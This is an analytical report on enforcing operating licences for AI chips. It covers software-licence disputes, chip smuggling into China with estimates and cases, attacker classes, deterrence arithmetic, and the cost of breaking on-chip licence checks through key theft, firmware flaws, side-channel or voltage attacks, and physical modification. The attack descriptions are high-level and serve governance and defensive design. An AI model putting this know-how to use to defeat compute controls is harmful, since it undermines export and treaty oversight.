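The dispute between the German engineering company Siemens and the data-center software maker VMware shows how a vendor can learn of undeclared use without any technical check. In September 2024, when Siemens wanted to renew its support, it sent VMware a list of the VMware software it was running. VMware alleges that the list included thousands more copies than Siemens had licensed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Siemens Accused of Using Unlicensed VMware Data-Center Software* (2025). CFO Dive noted that VMware had not formally audited Siemens.

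VMware sued Siemens in Delaware in March 2025 and says that Siemens refused to cooperate with an audit. Siemens wanted the case moved to Germany, but the judge agreed with VMware that the American court had jurisdiction, according to Techzine's *Early win VMware in lawsuit against Siemens*. VMware still has to prove its claims. It could bring them because Siemens is an identifiable company with assets and American subsidiaries, and because Siemens needed support badly enough to send the list.

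Self-reporting did much worse in a case where the customer was a government, which the law firm Wiley described in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026). In 2013 the U.S. Department of Defense licensed TETRA, a program from the company 4DD, for 64 processor cores and 50 users of a companion product. The program's copy detection was off for security reasons, so the government had to monitor its own copying, and it failed to. A contractor adapting the program to the government's networks made thousands of unauthorized copies.

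When 4DD complained, the government paid about $1.7 million for 168 cores. During the negotiations, an official ordered staff to delete every copy, although the government had not acknowledged that the copies existed. The Court of Federal Claims later found that the government had exceeded its license by more than 290,000 cores, about 1,700 times the number it had just paid for.

The court fined the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence and awarded 4DD $12.7 million. The award comes to less than $50 a core, against roughly $10,000 a core in the earlier settlement. In July 2026 an appeals court set the award aside and ordered the lower court to recalculate it, which could raise the sum. It also held that 4DD could not collect enhanced damages for willful copying, because the law does not allow them against the government. Without such damages, a government that conceals its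 copying risks little more than paying late for what it copied. 4DD was still better placed than most creditors of a state would be, because the government had agreed by statute to answer such claims in its own courts.

When export law governs a feature, Cisco requires authorization before use instead of letting customers pay later. On many of its routers, customers can send encrypted traffic above 250 megabits per second only after installing an authorization code tied to that device's serial number. A single setting on the customer's account used to unlock such features on every registered device, but that method no longer meets export requirements. Cisco must also report on the use of this software to the U.S. Commerce Department every six months, so customers have to buy it in advance. The code survives software upgrades and needs no regular renewal, so it is looser than the operating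 license that Petrie proposed. But it is stricter than the terms Cisco offers, often to the same customers, where a missed check would only cost it a fee and not break export law.

A chip regulator could set a grace period by the same rule, but it would count the harm an unauthorized buyer can do with each day of computing instead of the lost fee. In the example with 1,000 customers, the 90-day period stops being worthwhile once each dishonest customer does about $300 of harm a day instead of $10. A government that considers a smuggled cluster of chips worth stopping would put the harm far higher. Lockouts would still be expensive for honest data centers, so the regulator would need another way to protect them, such as issuing compute allowances ahead of time.

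## Who tries to defeat the license: customers, smugglers and states

A software vendor can offer a long grace period because few of its customers abuse it, and it can usually sue those who do. According to the third premise of the argument against lenient chip licenses, a regulator would face buyers who will pay to defeat the license check and whom the law may not reach. No government requires an operating license for AI chips yet, so the evidence comes from evasion of export rules. Buyers in China have paid smugglers hundreds of millions of dollars for chips that American law forbids anyone to send them, and some of those buyers would presumably also pay to restart an unlicensed chip. Whether the law can reach a buyer depends on who the buyer is.

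### Five kinds of attacker

CNAS calls anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism an adversary, even a company that only wants to evade a regulation. These adversaries differ greatly in what they gain, what they can spend and what they fear.

Careless customers are hardly attackers. A data-center operator forgets to request its next license, or moves chips to another building without telling the regulator. It gains a little time, spends nothing and corrects the mistake when someone points it out.

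An opportunistic copier bypasses a license check only when someone else has already worked out how. In software, the typical opportunistic copier is an engineer who downloads a patched copy of a design program. With AI chips, it might be a small company that finds modified firmware online and installs it because renewing licenses is a nuisance. The company would spend a few hours on the attempt and give up if it risked losing the manufacturer's support.

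A smuggling firm buys chips where it can do so legally and sells them where it can't. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, lists two brokers who each sold chips for about $50 million more than the server maker's price, one handling about 2,000 chips and the other 4,800. A firm like this can spend millions to avoid detection. Its operators fear prison, seizure of their goods and losing their suppliers.

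A covert state wants computing power for its armed forces, intelligence services or national companies, and can spend billions. It hides what it does because exposure would make it lose something, such as the benefits of a treaty or access to the chips it can still buy legally. An open state has the same aims and money, but it has almost nothing to lose from exposure because it has already lost those things or never had them.

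A government can move from covertly defeating a license to doing so openly without changing its aims. In April 2025 the United States began to require export licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By then, Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. Buyers who had lost their legal supply had less to lose by smuggling, although they also needed more chips. Stricter export rules can therefore make attackers more determined to defeat a chip license.

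### Consequences, techniques and budgets

CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings in which a chip might operate. They differ mainly in what happens to an attacker who is caught. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but where they can't, the chip itself has to resist tampering.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by the techniques they could realistically use. Commercial actors would mostly attack the logic of the license check, by modifying firmware or exploiting a flaw in how a chip validates its license. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries could also attack the hardware, for example by measuring a chip's power use to extract its secret key, or by disturbing its voltage during the license check. Nation-states could use specialized laboratories to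 open a chip and rewire its circuits.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, is a report on protecting the files that make up a trained AI model. It sorts attackers by their resources into five "operational capacity" (OC) classes. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers groups such as criminal syndicates, with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. OC4 is an operation with about a hundred people, up to $10 million and the help of a state. OC5 is a state's top-priority operation, with about a thousand people, years of work and up to $1 billion.

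Nobody designed these three schemes to fit together, so the match in this table is approximate.

| Attacker | What it gains | What it fears | CNAS setting | Ansari's tier | RAND class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless customer | A little time | A stopped cluster | Minimally adversarial | Commercial | None |
| Opportunistic copier | Less cost and paperwork | Loss of support | Minimally adversarial | Commercial | OC1 or OC2 |
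| Smuggling firm | The markup on resale | Prison, seizure, lost suppliers | Covertly adversarial | Commercial or non-state | OC3, with money for OC4 |
| Covert state | Computing power | Exposure | Covertly adversarial | Nation-state | OC4 or OC5 |
| Open state | Computing power | Very little | Openly adversarial | Nation-state | OC4 or OC5 |

The RAND classes fit chips least well. Someone who steals a model's files has to break in from outside but needs to succeed only once, because the thief can then copy the files indefinitely. A chip's owner has physical access from the start but must defeat the license on every chip it wants to use.

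The smuggling firm is also hard to classify, because it can buy skills that it lacks. The technology news site The Information uncovered a case in which a Chinese company paid $120 million for about 2,400 H100 chips. An OC4 operation costing the full $10 million would have added about 8% to that bill.

States that tamper covertly and states that tamper openly have the same laboratories and budgets, and differ only in their CNAS setting. A license that leaves evidence of tampering can restrain a covert state, but an open state can ignore the evidence.

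Ansari argues that imperfect tamper resistance is enough against commercial and non-state attackers if it makes circumvention more expensive than compliance. That standard suits someone copying software, who can comply by paying the fee, but not a buyer whom the regulator would refuse at any price. To deter that buyer, circumvention has to cost more than the use of the chip is worth, and companies in China have been paying about $50,000 for an H100.

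### When the risk of being caught is enough

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2007 paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, formally defined the covert adversary, who will cheat if it can get away with it but is deterred by the consequences of being caught. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments behave this way. They studied protocols that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. Designers of such protocols had usually assumed either that every party followed the rules while trying to learn what it could, which was optimistic, or that a cheater would do anything at all, which made the protocols slow. Aumann and Lindell's protocols catch any cheating with at least a fixed probability, which they called the deterrence factor.

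How high that probability must be depends on the cheater. Cheating doesn't pay when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If the cheater loses the gain, the penalty needed is smaller and equals the gain times the chance of escaping, divided by the chance of detection.

Epoch AI's median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25% of smuggled computing power has come to light. If a broker with a $50 million markup has the same chance of being caught, then, ignoring expenses, smuggling loses money on average only if the penalty is more than $200 million, or $150 million if the authorities also take the markup. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), says that several of the smuggling schemes reported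 in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. On paper, then, American law already came close to deterring such a broker.

But exposing a scheme doesn't always lead to a penalty. If only one exposed scheme in five led to one, the broker's risk of being penalized would be 5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Epoch AI's 25% estimate is also very uncertain. Its 90% range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

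Smugglers who make repeated deals are more likely to be caught. Prosecutors in Singapore allege that two companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions while having reason to believe the servers were linked to crime, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each of 41 deals carried an independent 5% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be 88%. Catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier deals, which is one reason Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades.

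A smuggler can avoid much of this risk by using a new company for each order. Grunewald and Fist report that a shell company, which exists on paper to hide its owner, takes hours or days to set up online and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to find out what it did.

Ansari applies the reasoning behind the deterrence condition to treaties that limit computing power. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the security on a single chip, so Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. If a government that has signed a treaty attacks its own chips, inspectors should be able to find evidence of the attack afterwards.

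The risk of detection deters a government only if it has something to lose. Suppose treaty membership is worth $20 billion to a government, mostly because members may buy chips, and secretly using unlicensed chips would be worth $4 billion. If getting caught means losing its membership, a detection chance above 20% deters it. If it has already left the treaty and other countries have stopped selling it chips, the penalty is zero, and even certain detection doesn't deter it. The same is true of a government that never accepted the rule.

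A treaty member can also reduce its expected penalty by working through a private company, which it can blame if inspectors find altered chips. The other members would then have to decide whether to punish a government on disputed evidence, possibly hurting their own trade. The covert-adversary condition fits a firm with assets and a reputation well, but it fits a treaty member only to the extent that the other members are willing to enforce the treaty.

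### How many chips smugglers move

In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024. In 2025 they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled in during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China gained that year, though the share could be from 1% to 40%.

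Grunewald and Fist reached the estimate by modeling two routes. In one, small traders buy chips from resellers through shell companies abroad, and the total is the number of vendors multiplied by the chips each sells in a year. In the other, a working cloud company in Southeast Asia acts as a front. They assumed between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. They assigned a 75% chance to the small traders being the only major route, 20% to both routes operating, and about 5% to the whole framework being wrong. They then drew random values for each input thousands of times and recorded the spread of results.

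The model's inputs are educated guesses. Vendor numbers came from journalists' interviews with sellers, who may exaggerate. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, but thought some were probably fake. They assumed that the cloud companies would keep their orders too small to attract news coverage and keep some chips running so that their data centers didn't look empty. The smugglers in the model are therefore covert adversaries by assumption.

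Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain (a median of 530,000) and the other on chips on sale in China (700,000).

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market on Grunewald and Fist's, so an error in the number of vendors or their sales would affect both. Epoch AI also counted the chips in public allegations, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, but the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of them. Still, both studies put the most likely figure in the hundreds of thousands. In his Senate testimony, Huang said the chips reached China through "our customers'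 customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against employees of Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and arrested one of its executives. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that had nowhere to put most of them, and that brokers then moved most of the servers to China. Epoch AI points out that the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, in April and May 2025. Officials had stopped some shipments to the recipient long before the charges became public.

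If the allegations are true, the people who ran the scheme had jobs, assets and homes within easy reach of American courts, and the threat of prosecution did not deter them. The profits may have been too large, or the organizers may have thought they would not be caught. The threat presumably did deter many others in the same position, who don't appear in any indictment.

The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less advanced. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia's inspections had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips might have gone to China, but the gap doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none reached China.

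Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the American investigation began that year, when officials noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June they inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it will not sell to. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on November 23, 2026, so the company now needs a license for American exports and will probably not get one.

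By early December, American authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired a law firm to count its chips. Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any hardware, and its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that there was no evidence any had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang testified on December 3 that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked, The Korea Times reported.

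### Reaching a state through the firms that supply it

States rarely buy smuggled chips directly. Every diversion case Epoch AI found went through middlemen, and it estimated that middlemen handle about 82% of smuggled chips. These are companies with bank accounts, staff and suppliers, so a regulator might be able to deter them even if it can't deter the state they supply. If so, chip licensing has more in common with software licensing than the third premise implies, at least at the point of purchase.

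Some evidence supports this view. The U.S. government has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In Singapore, five people and six companies face charges in the case involving the 917 servers, and The Straits Times reports that cases there are still pending. Losing a supplier can be worse for a middleman than a fine. Nvidia had an estimated 80% to 95% of the AI chip market in 2025, so a cloud company that Nvidia refused to supply had few alternatives, much as Siemens had little choice but to keep dealing with VMware.

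An operating license would also make smuggling less profitable, because buyers would pay less for a chip that might stop working. Of the two brokers in Epoch AI's list, one bought chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, so a 22% discount would have erased its markup. The other bought for $50 million and sold for $103 million, and a 51% discount would have done the same. A license check could therefore put some smugglers out of business even if it were breakable, as long as buyers believed it had a fair chance of holding. The effect would be smaller if the license made usable chips scarce enough to raise their price.

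But middlemen can be easy to replace. Grunewald and Fist describe how, in the $120 million case, a Malaysian broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company with its own website and email address. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center to deceive any Nvidia inspectors, and the chips were shipped to China some weeks later. An authority could blacklist that shell company without affecting the broker or the buyer. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export rules had one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. It spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist put smugglers' profits from just three reported cases at about $140 million.

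Enforcement is also slow. About two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the company's addition to the Entity List. Huang said he learned of the investigation sometime in 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported, but Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until the summer of 2025. Losing supply is a real threat to a middleman, but a middleman that expects to trade for two years first may accept that loss.

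The evidence on middlemen is also biased toward those investigators can find. Epoch AI notes that brokers have to advertise to find customers, while an end user's own scheme leaves much less for journalists to discover. A state that obtained chips through its own agents would probably be missing from the known cases.

Remote use is easier to police than smuggling because a customer who rents a chip never touches it and so can't tamper with it. The data center's owner holds the chip in a country whose courts can act, and could lose its operating licenses if it broke the rules. Ordinary commercial regulation would cover most of this use. For years Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology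 company Alibaba, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the deal told reporters. The Commerce Department put Apex on the Entity List too, citing a significant risk that it was or could become involved in smuggling, which Alibaba denies.

Once a chip is in China, neither courts nor suppliers have much influence over its holder. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal there, and Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit American investigators. Threatening to cut off supply affects only future purchases, since the holder already has the chip. A software vendor can use lawsuits and audits to deter misuse because it deals with the same customer, whether buying the license or running the program. A chip regulator may instead have to deal with a Malaysian company that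 buys the chip and a Chinese military laboratory that uses it.

The third premise therefore doesn't hold for everyone who handles a diverted chip. Prosecution, blacklisting and the risk of being left with worthless stock can deter many of the firms that move chips, and a regulator could deal with those firms partly as a software vendor deals with its customers. The premise does hold for a state that already has the chips and doesn't care who knows. The only protection left against such a state is the work needed to defeat the check on each chip.

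## How one break can free thousands of chips

How much work a state must do to defeat the license checks on its chips depends on whether it must break each one separately. A burglar who picks the lock of one apartment must still pick the next, but one who copies the building's master key can open them all. The fourth premise of the argument against lenient licenses is that attackers could find the equivalent of a master key for AI chips.

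Petrie, whose firmware design put the license check inside the chip, gave top priority to preventing scalable breaks, which are easy to repeat on thousands of chips. An attack that needs delicate work on the hardware may free one chip and still be of little use to the attacker, because nobody can train a large model on a single chip.

### What all the chips share

Every chip in Petrie's design depends on two secret keys, the regulator's for licenses and the manufacturer's for firmware. An attacker who obtained the regulator's key could write licenses that every chip would accept, without touching any of the chips, and one who obtained the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that has no license check. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal the firmware key if it could get an employee of the manufacturer to tamper with the firmware.

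A firmware mistake can do as much damage as a theft, because chips of the same model run the same firmware and a flaw in one signed release affects all of them. The manufacturer can publish a corrected release, but Petrie warns that owners who don't install it could exploit the flaw indefinitely. The regulator can push honest data centers to install the correction by refusing them further licenses until they do, but this doesn't work on an owner who is already using the flaw to run without licenses.

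Chips can also share a hardware flaw. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging would affect a whole production run.

### What each freed chip costs the attacker

An attacker pays some costs only once, such as the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to use it. It pays others for every chip, such as labor and machine time. If the one-time cost is *F*, the cost for each chip is *v*, and the attacker frees *n* chips, then each freed chip costs:

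*F*/*n* + *v*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *F* is $50 million and *v* is $1,000. An attacker with 50,000 chips pays $2,000 for each, about 7% of the price of a $30,000 chip. An attacker with 500 chips pays $101,000 for each, more than three times the chip's price. If *v* is $20,000 instead, the first attacker pays $21,000 per chip and the second pays $120,000.

| Chips freed | Share of the fixed cost | Total per chip if *v* is $1,000 | Total per chip if *v* is $20,000 |
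|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $120,000 |
| 5,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $30,000 |
| 50,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $21,000 |
| 500,000 | $100 | $1,100 | $20,100 |

A high fixed cost protects the license against small attackers but not against large ones, who can spread it over many chips. Only a high cost per chip, *v*, deters an attacker with a large fleet. Raising *v* from $1,000 to $20,000 increases the total cost for 50,000 chips from $100 million to $1.05 billion, slightly more than the budget of the best-funded attackers in RAND's classification.

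The same formula gives the smallest fleet for which a break is worth developing. If buyers would pay up to $30,000 on top of the price of a locked chip to make it work, the break pays for itself at about 1,700 chips when *v* is $1,000 and at 5,000 chips when *v* is $20,000, but never when *v* is above $30,000.

The number of chips in the formula includes every chip the break can free, whoever owns it. A smuggling firm with 2,000 chips might not spend $50 million on a break, but it could buy one from somebody who sells to fifty such firms. So a regulator can't assume that a scalable break is too expensive for small buyers just because none of them could develop it alone.

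### Two commercial checks and how long they held

In February 2021 Nvidia began to limit how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, because miners were buying up the cards and it wanted to leave more of them for gamers. The limiter roughly halved a card's mining performance. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported its first failure on March 15, weeks after it appeared. Nvidia had accidentally disabled it in one of its own software releases. The company withdrew the release, but copies were already available elsewhere, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

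Outsiders later defeated the limiter in stages. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* recounts that one group restored about 70% of full mining performance on the limited cards. Almost a year after Nvidia introduced the cards, another group announced that it had restored 100% on all but the newest version, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that the group also reached 90% on the newest version. Once a bypass existed, using it on one more card cost the owner almost nothing.

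The limiter was harder to design than a chip license would be, because it had to recognize mining and leave games alone. For this reason, Petrie expected a license check to be simpler to build. The later bypasses are therefore weaker evidence against a chip license than the first failure, which came from an error in a software release. A manufacturer that issues firmware for licensed chips could make a similar error.

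Microsoft's Xbox One game console resisted piracy much longer. It went on sale in November 2013, and no public method of playing copied games on it appeared in its first ten years. Its designers had to protect games from the console's owner, who could take the machine apart. Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained in a 2019 talk that they based the strength of the physical protection on the value of the games an attacker could gain. An attack that costs more than $600 per console isn't worthwhile for a player who would copy ten $60 games.

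The designers tried to keep *v* in the formula above what an attacker could gain from one console. A chip license could follow the same rule, but a $30,000 chip is worth fifty times as much as the ten games, so its protection would have to be far stronger. The attackers would also differ. The Xbox One withstood people who wanted free games or a technical challenge, but nobody had a reason to spend $50 million breaking it.

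How long a check holds matters because chips become obsolete. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, assume that AI chips last about three years, or that owners move to a new generation every two. If the manufacturer fixes known flaws in each generation, attackers have to pay much of *F* again. A check that held as long as the Xbox One's would outlast the chip. If it held only as long as the mining limiter, the attacker would still have most of the chip's useful life.

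### Protecting the keys and the firmware

Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license, so that a thief with one regulator's key could not issue licenses. Requiring every regulator's signature would let any one of them stop all the chips, by refusing or by losing its key. Requiring two signatures out of three avoids this. If each key has a 5% chance of theft during the chips' lifetime and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is about 0.7%. The chance is higher if the regulators buy the same security equipment or employ the same contractor, because one method of theft might then work against all of them.

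Signing with several keys is ordinary cryptography, but Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties jointly authorize AI computing. Such a system would also need rules for choosing the signatories and for what happens when one doesn't respond. These rules matter to honest owners, whose chips would stop if two governments refused to cooperate.

Key rotation, in which the regulator replaces its key regularly or after a suspected theft, limits how long a stolen key is useful. It has the same weakness as a firmware fix. The matching public key is in the firmware, so the owner of a smuggled chip can decline the update, and the chip will accept licenses signed with the stolen key for as long as the chip works.

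A regulator could instead give each batch of chips its own key, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends. Suppose an attacker has collected 50,000 chips that come equally from 20 batches. One stolen key then frees 2,500 of them. If stealing each key costs $50 million, the fixed cost is $20,000 per chip, compared with $1,000 if one key freed all 50,000. But a single theft may still obtain all 20 keys if the regulator keeps them in one place, so the benefit depends on how well the regulator separates the people and buildings that protect them.

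Nvidia's H100 can already reject old firmware, as Petrie's design requires, and its product brief also lists a way to revoke firmware keys. These features are inexpensive to run, but the manufacturer must raise the minimum version carefully, because an owner who installs a faulty release can't go back to the old one, and a bad update could stop a working data center. They also don't protect against a flaw in the current release until someone discovers it.

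The main defense against such a break is to find flaws before attackers do. Petrie proposes independent testing and a reward program for researchers who report flaws privately, perhaps run by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, which announced a $20 million cybersecurity competition in 2023. Attackers might offer more. A flaw that freed 50,000 chips, each worth $30,000 more when unlocked, could be worth up to $1.5 billion to the buyers. The program would probably attract researchers who would never sell to a smuggler, but it can't outbid a state.

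Petrie's 2025 paper suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to catch backdoors inserted during production. If 1% of the chips had a backdoor, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million, a small sum for a production run worth billions. Recognizing the backdoor in a sampled chip is harder. O'Gara and colleagues point out that as chips become more complex, it gets harder for attackers to find the security features, but also harder for defenders to find hidden changes.

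### Thousands of checks on one chip

Better protection of keys and firmware raises the fixed cost of a break. The 2025 off-switch design is meant to raise the cost of breaking each chip by putting thousands of license checks on it instead of one. Each check is a small circuit, which Petrie calls a security block, that controls a simple operation the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing data.

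Each block keeps its own allowance and requests its own licenses, much as a whole chip does in the fallback version of Petrie's firmware design. When its allowance runs out, a block stops its operation and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker has to bypass the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

When a chip has many blocks, even a small failure rate per block can leave most chips locked. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and needs all of them to work. An attacker whose method worked on 99.99% of blocks would free only about 37% of the chips, and at 99.9% the attacker would free almost none. The regulator would benefit less if the chip could do useful work with some of its blocks still locked.

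Petrie wants the design to stop a secret, privately funded project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. For 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip. The paper treats withstanding a state that attacks openly as a separate, more ambitious goal.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit, because security circuits in smartcards and payment terminals need extra space to resist attacks. Some of those defenses protect secrets stored on the device, but Petrie's main design stores none because each block needs only the regulator's public key. Even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of the chip.

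The design is still only a proposal, and its other drawbacks are harder to reduce. Chip makers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into their layouts, and a fault in one could stop a legitimate chip from working. Each round of licensing would also send about 10 kilobytes out of the data center, which could worry operators who keep their chips off the internet to prevent leaks.

Blocks are independent only if they don't share a weakness. If every block has the same logical flaw, 10,000 blocks are no better than one, and a thief with the regulator's key can license them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none. That would require designing and testing each kind separately.

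### Enclosures that disable the chip

Another way to raise an attacker's cost per chip is to seal each chip in an enclosure with sensors that detect attempts to open it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that responds by erasing the chip's secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. An attacker who makes a mistake loses a $30,000 chip.

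Manufacturers already sell similar protection for smaller devices. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the U.S. government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although attackers had broken an older IBM model. Few people outside the companies know how the current devices work, so the lack of a public break is only moderate evidence that they are secure.

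AI chips are much harder to enclose because of their heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, and that researchers have not tested anti-tamper methods extensively on high-performance chips.

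Repairs are another problem, since technicians can't open the enclosure to replace a part. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. An owner could install spare chips inside each enclosure, but would pay for chips that are usually idle.

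False alarms add to the cost. Suppose each enclosure has a 1-in-100,000 chance per day of a false alarm from vibration or a temperature change. A cluster of 16,000 chips in separate enclosures would lose about 58 chips a year, worth $1.75 million, even if nobody tampered with any of them. An enclosure that only erased keys would cause less damage, but the owner would still have to get each chip back into service.

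A single enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design and would leave the chips' layout unchanged, but it would lower the attacker's cost per chip. If breaking into an enclosure costs $20,000 and it contains 72 chips, the attacker pays less than $280 per chip.

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in cost for this kind of protection, and perhaps 5% if regulations required it, but they don't estimate what an enclosure would cost. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for the technology, set a stricter goal that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. It aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still listed the design as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

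Neither hardware approach would help soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in advanced AI development, from when a manufacturer started work. The manufacturer would keep selling less protected chips for part of that time, and those chips would still work after the new ones arrived.

### Whether a state can industrialize physical attacks

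Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale even for states, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. If this is right, a state would need a shared flaw or a stolen key to free a large fleet, and a regulator could concentrate on preventing those. Petrie's 2025 paper adds that the circuits on the newest chips are finer than the most common editing tools can resolve, which should also make physical attacks slow.

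Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They expect that a state openly breaking a treaty could assign thousands of experts to the problem and set up a systematic process for disabling the mechanism on many chips. They say whether that works depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification.

Labor would probably not be the obstacle. Suppose freeing a chip takes a skilled technician a week. A thousand technicians, about the number RAND assumes for a state's top-priority operation, could free 50,000 chips in a year of 50 working weeks. At $100,000 a year per technician, labor would add only $2,000 to the cost of each chip.

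Equipment could be a greater obstacle. If each chip needed 40 hours on a $5 million machine that ran 8,000 hours a year, one machine could free 200 chips a year. Freeing 50,000 in a year would take 250 machines, costing $1.25 billion. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks and each block took one minute of machine time, the same job would take more than 1,000 machines. A state could free the chips more slowly, but they would lose value in the meantime.

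The success rate could matter more than either. Suppose the work costs $1,000 per chip and every failure ruins a $30,000 chip. If nine attempts in ten succeed, each freed chip costs about $4,400, including the chips lost. If only half succeed, it costs $32,000. A state could lower its failure rate with practice, as a factory does, so its first hundred attempts might be a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

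There is some evidence that such work can reach industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centers. Rearranging parts on a circuit board is much coarser work than altering circuits inside a chip, and those cards had no enclosures that destroyed them when opened. But the reports show that people will set up production lines to get around limits on AI hardware when the chips are valuable enough. O'Gara and colleagues also note that some tools for attacking hardware are becoming cheaper.

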